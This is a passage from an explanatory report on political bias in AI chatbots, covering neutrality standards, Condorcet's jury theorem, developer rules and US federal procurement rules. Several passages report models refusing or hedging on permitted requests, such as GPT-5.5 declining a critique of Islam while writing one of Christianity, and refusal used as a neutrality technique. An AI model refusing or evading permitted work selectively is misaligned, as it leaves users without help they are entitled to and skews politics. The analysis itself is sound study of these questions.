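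With clear evidence, the models scored similarly for each German party, between 94% and 99%. Gaps appeared when the evidence was poor. Without a relevant passage, Qwen scored 28 points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the others. The models also toned down parties' language, particularly that of Die Linke and the far-right AfD. GPT did this less when the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Party A", so the names explain part of the effect. A reader who sees only a softened version may not recognise the party's argument at a public meeting.

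No human checked the judges' verdicts, and the judges disagreed most about softened language. The scoring also counts a small unsupported detail the same as an invented policy. For these reasons, the differences between conditions are more informative than the scores themselves.

### Will people's views converge or split apart?

Relying on AI could make a society's political views more alike or more divided. If many people rely on one system, they may all adopt its political tilt and repeat its mistakes. Views may instead diverge if each person receives a version that suits them, and people may lose the shared facts they need to argue with each other.

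Suppose Democrats average 30 and Republicans 70 on a 100-point scale of support for a conservative policy. If both groups shift toward the views of one left-leaning system, they might move to 25 and 60. The average falls from 50 to 42.5, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 35. If each group instead gets answers that match its own views, they might move to 25 and 75. The average stays at 50, but the gap grows to 50. Researchers therefore have to measure both the average and the gap, and should do the same for factual beliefs, such as whether unemployment has risen.

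Comparing AI users with non-users, or users of one system with users of another, wouldn't be enough to show AI's effect, because the groups differ in other ways. Zu found that the political topics people raise vary between AI platforms and regions, much as they do between older media. If conservatives prefer Grok, its users will be conservative whether or not it influences them. A convincing study would randomly assign thousands of people to different systems, with and without memory, and follow them for months. Both effects could occur together. For example, everyone could receive the same wrong deadline but a different account of the candidates.

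### Political arguments on Reddit after ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) looks for such effects on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. It concludes that the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 made comments more ideologically polarised but less hostile. The evidence for the fall in hostility is better than that for the rise in polarisation.

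The study covers 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people. The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by its use of phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. They labelled people as liberal-leaning, neutral or conservative-leaning by their average comment score from June to November 2021. Then they compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's launch with the same months a year earlier. This method, called difference-in-differences, is meant to remove seasonal changes.

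By this calculation, liberals' comments became 0.0030 more liberal after the launch and conservatives' comments 0.0026 more conservative. But the coefficients that Wang and colleagues report also show where the effect comes from. Adding them up gives each group's average in each period, relative to autumn 2021 (positive numbers are more conservative):

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
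|---|---|---|
| September–November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022–February 2023 | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

Between the last two periods, when ChatGPT arrived, liberals moved only 0.0001 to the left and conservatives only 0.0003 to the left. The calculation shows polarisation because both groups had moved towards the centre a year earlier and didn't do so again.

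The earlier move could be a statistical artefact called regression to the mean. Suppose someone who rarely discusses politics happens to write "gun violence" twice in October 2021. Those two comments lead the researchers to label this person liberal-leaning, and they also make the person's autumn average look liberal. By winter the person is no longer using the phrase, so the average falls back towards zero. This would happen in the comparison year but not in the year of ChatGPT's launch, because all of autumn 2021 lies within the months used to label people.

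Regression to the mean would also be strongest among people who write few comments, since chance affects their averages most. The measured polarisation was about four times as large among less active commenters. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of heavier reliance on ChatGPT, and these commenters did write longer and more machine-like comments after the launch, relative to the year before. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they found a deviation from the previous year's pattern, not that people moved apart in absolute terms. Repeating the analysis with people labelled by their comments from an earlier period, such as spring 2021, would show whether the effect remains.

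The measurements are weak as well. At least half of all comments score exactly zero, and the scores barely agree with those of seven other methods of classifying political text (the highest correlation is about 0.03). The researchers also treat the 30% of comments that look least human as AI-assisted, although the real share was probably far smaller. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) used a strict detector on long Reddit comments and found that machine-written text in r/politics peaked at 1.28%, in September 2023. That estimate is deliberately low, and a slightly looser detector doubled the total across the forums studied. Still, so little AI text seems unlikely to have changed the politics of the whole forum within weeks.

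Hostility fell slightly after the launch, by about 0.004 on a measure that typically varies by 0.12 between comments. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the fall, because the researchers didn't label people by their hostility. Even comments classified as human became less hostile, which Wang and colleagues attribute to people adapting to a politer forum. But the midterm elections had taken place three weeks before the launch, and the comparison year had none, so people may have calmed down because the campaign was over.

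### When everyone asks the same source

Shared dependence on AI could be harmful even if the AI is more accurate than its users. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, explains why. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each person judges independently and is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

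With three people who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For 101 people, the same calculation adds up the chances that 51 or more are right:

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k), for k from 51 to 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. The answer is about 98%. The majority does so well because independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

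Now suppose all 101 people defer to one AI that is right 80% of the time. Each person has improved, from 60% to 80%, but the group has fallen from 98% to 80%, because everyone is wrong on the same occasions. The group can lose this much even if most people still think for themselves:

| People who defer to the AI | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 87% |
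| 40 | 80% |
| 101 | 80% |

If 40 people defer to an AI that is wrong, all 40 vote for the wrong answer. The group can then reach the right answer only if at least 51 of the other 61 people are right, which almost never happens.

Using several AI systems helps if they make different mistakes. If three independent systems are each right 80% of the time, their majority answer is right about 90% of the time. But systems that learn from similar text and cite the same websites are unlikely to be independent, so three that agree may all be repeating an error from the same voter-guide site.

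The theorem's assumption that voters judge independently often fails in politics, even without AI, because many voters watch the same television channels and listen to the same friends. If all 101 people had previously repeated one newspaper that was right 70% of the time, switching to the AI would raise the group's accuracy to 80%. Therefore, 98% is the wrong baseline for most real electorates.

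Voters may also be wrong more often than right, perhaps because of a common misconception. If each of 101 independent voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and deferring to the AI would make it right far more often.

The theorem also requires a question with a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether a tariff raised the price of washing machines, even if it is hard to find. But whether protecting steelworkers justifies higher prices depends on what people value, so being "right 60% of the time" has no agreed meaning. If everyone adopts one AI's answer to that question, a different problem arises, because the vote no longer records what the voters themselves want.

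### A correct answer or understanding?

Nobody can check everything they believe, so relying on AI isn't irrational merely because the user can't verify the answer. In the 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all the work. Hardwig argued that it can be rational to believe an expert without having the expert's evidence, and that refusing to may leave a person with worse beliefs.

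In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The layperson can compare how they argue, check their credentials, interests and past record, and find out what other experts think. But Goldman warned that agreement from other experts adds little if they merely repeat the first. Agreement among people who all defer to one AI adds little for the same reason.

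Voters can check some chatbot answers, such as a district number, against the state's official website, and stop trusting a chatbot that gets them wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a technology is a legitimate authority for a task when people sufficiently understand what it can and can't do, and that people learn through experience how much to trust it. The owner of a washing machine, for example, soon learns how accurate its predicted finishing time is. People rarely get such feedback on political answers, since someone who chose a candidate because of a misreported position may never find out about the error. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a fluent, finished answer makes it easier to skip checking altogether.

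Even when people are justified in trusting an AI, they may get only a correct answer from it. The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that something is right from understanding why. Someone who understands can explain the reasons in their own words and apply them to a similar case. A voter looking for their polling place needs only the correct answer. But a voter who has only been told to vote no on a rent control measure can't say what its supporters would reply, or whether the advice would change if the measure exempted new buildings.

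A chatbot can supply those reasons too, and a patient reader may understand them as well as someone who reads a good newspaper would. Most of the experiments can't show how often this happens, because they test whether people agree with true statements, which people can do without knowing why the statements are true. BallotBot's in-depth questions came closer to measuring understanding. A better test would let people research the rent control measure with a chatbot, then take the chatbot away, change one of the measure's terms, and ask them to explain how each side's argument would change.

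## Can an AI be politically neutral?

No AI can be politically neutral in every sense, because people use the word for several standards that sometimes require opposite answers. Developers can still choose a standard and make a model less one-sided by it. Since 2025, the US government has required language models sold to federal agencies to be neutral, which gives officials a say in what the word means.

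### Five meanings of neutrality

The table shows how an agent would handle a question of fact, "Do tariffs raise prices?", and a question of values, "Should abortion be legal?", under five common ideas of neutrality.

| Meaning of neutrality | Do tariffs raise prices? | Should abortion be legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer | No answer | No answer |
| Equal space for each side | As many sentences for "no" as for "yes" | As many sentences for opponents of legal abortion as for supporters |
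| Equal treatment of mirror-image requests | Equally good speeches for and against the claim | Equally good speeches for and against legal abortion |
| The median citizen's position | Whatever the middle voter believes | In the United States, probably "in some circumstances" |
| Following the evidence | Usually yes for the taxed goods, by an amount that varies | No answer, because evidence alone can't settle it |

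An agent that gave both sides equal space on whether tariffs raise prices would spend half its answer on the claim that they never do, which conflicts with the evidence. An agent that adopted the median citizen's view would be right only when that citizen was, and a successful advertising campaign could change its answer even if prices stayed the same.

Research can help establish whether an abortion ban reduces the number of abortions or how it affects women's health, but it can't establish whether a fetus has the same right to life as a newborn, or how to weigh that right against a woman's control over her body. If an AI adopted the median position in each user's country, people who think abortion kills a person and people who think any ban violates women's rights would both reject its answer. The AI would also give users in Poland and Sweden different answers to the same moral question.

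One test of political neutrality is whether an agent treats mirror-image requests equally, such as requests for speeches on opposite sides of an issue. This works well for abortion, where each side has serious arguments. But the test doesn't cover how an agent should answer a direct question, and an honest agent might fail it on tariffs. If most of the evidence supports one side, the agent can't support both speeches equally well without omitting or inventing something.

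Declining to answer avoids these problems but leaves the user without help. A pregnant woman who asks what her state's abortion law allows needs to know, and her question has a factual answer even though people disagree about whether abortion is moral.

A reasonable approach is to follow the evidence on facts and treat the sides equally on values, but many questions involve both. Whether a tariff is "working", for example, depends on what happened to prices and on how much someone cares about jobs in steel mills. An agent or its developer has to decide which parts of a question are factual, and political opponents often disagree about that too.

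### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They give several reasons why nobody can fully achieve it:

- **The centre is a position.** Moderates have political views, so moving a model from the left to the middle only changes which views it favours.
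- **Inaction has effects.** Refusing to take part in a dispute tends to help whichever side is already stronger.
- **Neutrality depends on values.** It assumes that tolerance and civility are good, which some political movements deny.
- **Nobody can fully verify it.** The consequences of an answer are uncertain, and a developer's intentions are hard to know.
- **Models learn from people.** Training text and human ratings carry political leanings, and even a model that is neutral on average will write some lopsided answers.

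These arguments are stronger against some meanings of neutrality than others. The point about moderates is a strong objection to using the median citizen as a standard, but a model could still write equally good speeches for two sides. The point about inaction matters when a refusal keeps someone from registering to vote, but much less when a model declines to provide an argument the user can easily find elsewhere. Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge a rival view that some forms of neutrality are possible if one accepts that they rest on values such as tolerance.

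Fisher and colleagues base their practical conclusion on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, each with a drawback.

| Technique | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines the request | The user gets no help |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | The reply can confuse or hint at an answer |
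| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | A label marks a biased answer as biased | The bias remains |
| Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets the same treatment | The answer ignores personal circumstances |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics | The answer reinforces existing views |
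| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leanings compete | Users face contradictory and sometimes unsafe systems |

Avoiding a political question isn't always neutral. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take that as an endorsement. A developer who promises "neutrality" could mean uniform neutrality, where memory never changes a political answer, or its opposite, reflective neutrality, where memory always does.

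Fisher and colleagues also tested several models to see which techniques they used. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling it in 20.8%. The researchers wanted direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time.

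The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and people who checked a small sample agreed with it only 75% of the time. The human rights questions still illustrate the problem with pluralism, since a model that learns to present both sides may do so where its developer thinks only one side is acceptable. The developer's list of such cases can also be disputed, because the declaration includes a right to paid holidays as well as a ban on slavery.

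### Who decides when an AI should take a stance?

In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that both were bad and that each person had to decide. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall uses this case to argue that a model should take a stance when the evidence is overwhelming, and explain the main perspectives and trade-offs when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on competing values.

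Hall concedes that deciding when evidence is settled is "enormously difficult", and proposes disclosure as the remedy. Developers would publish when a model stays neutral, when it asserts a conclusion, and how they checked this. Outside organisations would verify that the account was clear and accurate without dictating the conclusions. On contested questions of value, Hall wants the default to reflect the judgements of ordinary Americans, because otherwise governments or a few technology executives would choose it.

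In the survey by Hall, Westwood and Grimmer, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. This suggests that a default acceptable across parties is possible. But the same people rated both slant and quality, so some may have called an answer slanted because they disliked it. Fisher and colleagues cite other research in which people preferred models that reinforced their views. Both findings could be true, since someone might rate a balanced answer highly in a survey and still return to a chatbot that agrees with them.

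Public judgement is a better guide to whether an answer sounds fair than to whether it is complete. Most raters might find an answer about abortion balanced because few of them have heard the argument it omits. Hall would therefore test factual accuracy separately from slant. The developer would still have to decide which test applies to a question such as whether a tax will reduce employment, but disclosing that choice would at least let critics dispute it.

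### The case for openly partisan systems

Another approach is to let users choose among openly partisan systems instead of seeking one neutral system. American newspapers once worked this way. Hall cites research by Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, who found that almost 90% of the urban daily papers covering politics in 1870 advertised a connection to a party. A reader who knew that a paper was Republican could discount its praise of Republicans. Similarly, a voter could use a like-minded AI system for advice and an opposing one to hear the other side.

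Competition could also limit the damage from any one system's errors, which matters if much of the electorate would otherwise depend on it. Fisher and colleagues connect the idea to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in 1919 that the best ideas prevail through competition. They add that most current models lean left, so the necessary variety doesn't yet exist.

Their formal definition of diversity is too weak for this argument, because it requires only that the variance of the systems' answers exceed some threshold. If answers are scored from −5 (far left) to +5 (far right), systems at −2 and +2 have a variance of 4, but so do systems at −5 and −1, both of which lean left. A balanced market needs systems on both sides, and people need to know which way each one leans.

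A system's partisan brand doesn't reliably predict its answers. Arya and Truth Search, both from conservative social networks, each gave many left-leaning answers in at least one test. When Brookings asked Truth Search about funding for public broadcasters, it cited one relevant article and others on unrelated subjects, such as the Chinese Communist Party. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a system's leanings on several dimensions, with separate labels for different countries and languages.

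Brookings opposes rival partisan chatbots because they would further divide people who already get their information from separate sources. That objection is strongest if most people use only the system they agree with. Partisan systems would improve political understanding mainly for users willing to use more than one, and those users may need the help least.

### Character training and published rules

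Developers of mainstream systems mostly aim for both equal treatment and factual accuracy. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms where possible and represent several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. It also wants Claude to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support.

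Since early 2024, Anthropic has used character training to move its models towards these aims. It describes the desired traits in the first person, then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that better match these descriptions. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views.

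Anthropic's aims for Claude can conflict. Under one trait, Claude should not write rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", but Anthropic also wants it to make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. A good speech against rent control meets the second aim but might violate the first, depending on what "unduly" means. Anthropic calls its training on these traits experimental. It compared Claude with other companies' models, not with a version of Claude that lacked this training, so we can't tell from its results how much the traits contributed.

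Anthropic also puts instructions on political topics in the Claude app's system prompt, though it reports that they don't always work. Businesses that use Claude through the API don't have to follow the same standards and can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its AI assistant, has a section titled "Seek the truth together". The February 2025 version tells the assistant not to pursue its own agenda and to describe significant views fairly, giving each attention according to its support. On moral questions, the assistant should generally explain the context without taking a stance, but it should state clearly that fundamental human rights violations such as slavery and genocide are wrong. Under these rules, views should not automatically get equal space. Applying the rules also requires judging what counts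 as support, since a view can have many adherents and little evidence.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) presents a more direct training method from researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the University of California, Berkeley. The method aims to reduce slant rather than change stated opinions. In one example of slant, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-part critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms of particular laws and movements.

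To measure such differences, they paired 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and labor unions with the Chamber of Commerce. They asked models to argue that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong, using five wordings, which makes 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 pairs of requests. A judge model then produced two scores:

- **Sentiment Consistency** measures whether the two answers use similar rhetoric. The judge looks for 38 techniques, such as loaded words, selective evidence and hedging only the claims that help one side.
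- **Helpfulness Consistency** measures how fully each answer does what the user asked.

The second name is misleading because the score averages helpfulness across both sides and doesn't compare them. A model that fully helped the left and half-helped the right would score 75%, the same as a model that averaged 75% for each side.

Phan and colleagues first tested whether instructions were enough. Adding Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its Sentiment Consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its Helpfulness Consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%. However, the judge marks a two-sided reply to a one-sided request as unhelpful. Someone who asks how bad socialism is may want a fair assessment, so part of the drop in Helpfulness Consistency reflects a disagreement about what a neutral assistant should do.

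The training itself has five steps:

1. **Choose topics.** The researchers took about 1,000 entries from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A language model kept about 500 with a clear left-right division in American or Western politics.
2. **Write two sets of prompts.** One set of 500 asks how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position is. The other 500 make open requests, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi".
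3. **Create reference answers.** For each open request, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. Its instructions told it to sound neutral and make no false claims.
4. **Score new answers.** The model in training answered the prompts, and Gemini judged the results. For open requests, it placed each answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with 3 midway between the reference answers, and also rated its helpfulness.
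5. **Adjust the weights.** Reinforcement learning made answers with higher rewards more likely.

The reward for an answer to an open request is its balance score multiplied by its helpfulness score. An answer at the midpoint scores 4 for balance, one leaning slightly to either side scores 2, and one leaning strongly scores 1. A helpful answer scores 3 for helpfulness, a noncommittal one scores 1, and a broken one scores 0.

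A balanced and helpful answer therefore scores 4 × 3 = 12, a helpful answer with a slight lean scores 2 × 3 = 6, and a balanced but evasive answer scores 4 × 1 = 4. This discourages the model from avoiding the subject to appear balanced. For requests to praise or criticise something, the reward depends only on helpfulness and ranges from −4 for a refusal or extreme hedging to +2 for a direct, thoughtful answer.

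The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, and used GPT-5.5 as the judge for the final tests.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Anthropic's even-handedness score | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals on Anthropic's prompts | 4% | 0% |

Grok 4.1 Fast, the best untrained competitor on the first two measures, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. The improvement on Anthropic's prompts is the most persuasive result, since those prompts differ substantially from the training prompts. The exact level of the other scores depends on the judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the trained model scored 45.2% for Sentiment Consistency, still higher than the other models it judged.

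Training also changed how the model chose between policies, although none of the training prompts asked it to make such choices. On a scale derived from simulated preferences of American politicians, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0. It also came closer to valuing people's lives equally. Before training, its choices between outcomes for different groups implied that it valued people of other political orientations differently from moderates, by an average factor of about 28. After training, the factor was about 5.

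The fall in refusals helps propagandists as well as students preparing for debates, because the training rewards the model for making whatever political case a user requests. Equal treatment doesn't prevent this, since a model can be equally useful to propagandists on both sides.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint depends on the reference answers. If Gemini's right-wing answers are milder than its left-wing ones, the model will learn a centre that is too far left. The choice of model to write the reference answers matters, because most of GPT-5.5's pairs were too similar to be useful, while nearly all of Gemini's were clearly distinct. Human-written reference answers would be a useful check.

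Even a perfect midpoint could be wrong on a factual question. Banning false claims from the reference answers reduces this risk, but a selection of true statements can still mislead. Scoring paired subjects has a similar weakness. It pairs *The Guardian* with the *Daily Mail*, but an honest critic would treat them differently if one had a worse record of accuracy. Phan and colleagues also tested only single answers, mostly on American and Western topics. An agent trained this way might write even-handed answers but still search for or open sources from one side.

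### The US government's rules

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated reason is that Americans will rely on AI to learn and get information, and that ideological agendas built into models can make their output less accurate. The order describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most destructive of these ideologies. Its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images, and another that celebrated the achievements of other races but refused to celebrate those of white people.

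The order applies to what federal agencies buy, not to the private market. Agencies may buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and objective and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not to skew their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

The neutrality principle forbids developers to "intentionally" encode partisan judgements, so an unintended lean from training text may not violate that part of the rule. The principle also exempts judgements that the user asked for or can readily see. Vendors can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or evaluation results, without revealing the model's weights. The order therefore relies partly on what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency.

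On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025). The guidance requires agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too.

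At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, resources for users, and a way to report biased outputs. It may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts. The guidance sets no passing score for these tests. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the executive order requires the vendor to pay for removing the system.

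Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance in *Lawfare* for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the government, has since written more detailed terms. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality. It would also have barred systems from refusing government requests on the basis of the company's discretionary policies, and would have let the government test systems with its own benchmarks and keep those benchmarks secret.

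GSA published a revised draft in June. The draft dropped the ban on such refusals but made the neutrality duty stricter by requiring contractors to "ensure" compliance (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). It also replaced the reference to DEI with a general reference to "ideological dogma". The government would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it used the results against a contractor. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the draft, including its neutrality principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

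At the start of October, GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, which let it use the terms before completing formal rulemaking. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives 19 October as the effective date and reports that GSA made some changes industry groups had requested, so the terms now in force may differ from the June draft. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), people who had commented on earlier drafts expressed relief at the new clause but still worried about how it would work in practice.

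### Should the state define neutrality?

The strongest argument for the federal rules is that the government is a customer, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. The government is responsible for the information its staff use, and a benefits office shouldn't give citizens partisan answers.

Critics reply that the order's idea of neutrality is itself political. Brookings objects to its broad definition of ideological bias, which covers concepts that researchers study and dispute, such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". If an official asks for a summary of research on racial discrimination in hiring, the truth-seeking principle requires the model to report relevant findings, but a cautious vendor might train it to avoid the terms researchers use. The order also names no comparable right-wing ideology.

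Removing DEI from the contract terms answers part of this objection, but a general ban on "ideological dogma" also gives officials more discretion. A later administration could apply the same words to opposition to abortion or support for free markets. Secret benchmarks make such political uses harder to detect. Secrecy has a practical justification, since vendors could train a model to pass a published test without improving its other answers. Independent auditors with access to the benchmarks could check them for political bias without publishing them.

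The rules may also affect people who never use a government system, because a vendor could find it cheaper to change one model for everyone than to maintain a separate federal one. Regulating private chatbots directly would face a constitutional obstacle. Fisher and colleagues note that the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals', and that the Supreme Court has treated content moderation as protected expression.

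From 1949 to 1987, the US Fairness Doctrine required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall notes that many people believe it led stations to avoid controversy instead. An AI vendor worried about losing a contract could similarly train its model to refuse political questions, which can leave an official without information they need.

European rules focus more on elections than on ideology. The EU's AI Act classifies systems intended to influence an election or people's votes as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Most chatbots are not intended for this, so it is less clear how the category applies when one gives voting advice. In guidelines issued in 2024, the European Commission advised very large platforms and search engines to base AI-generated election information on reliable sources and warn users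 about possible errors. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested chatbots' voting advice, found it unreliable and told voters not to use chatbots for that purpose.
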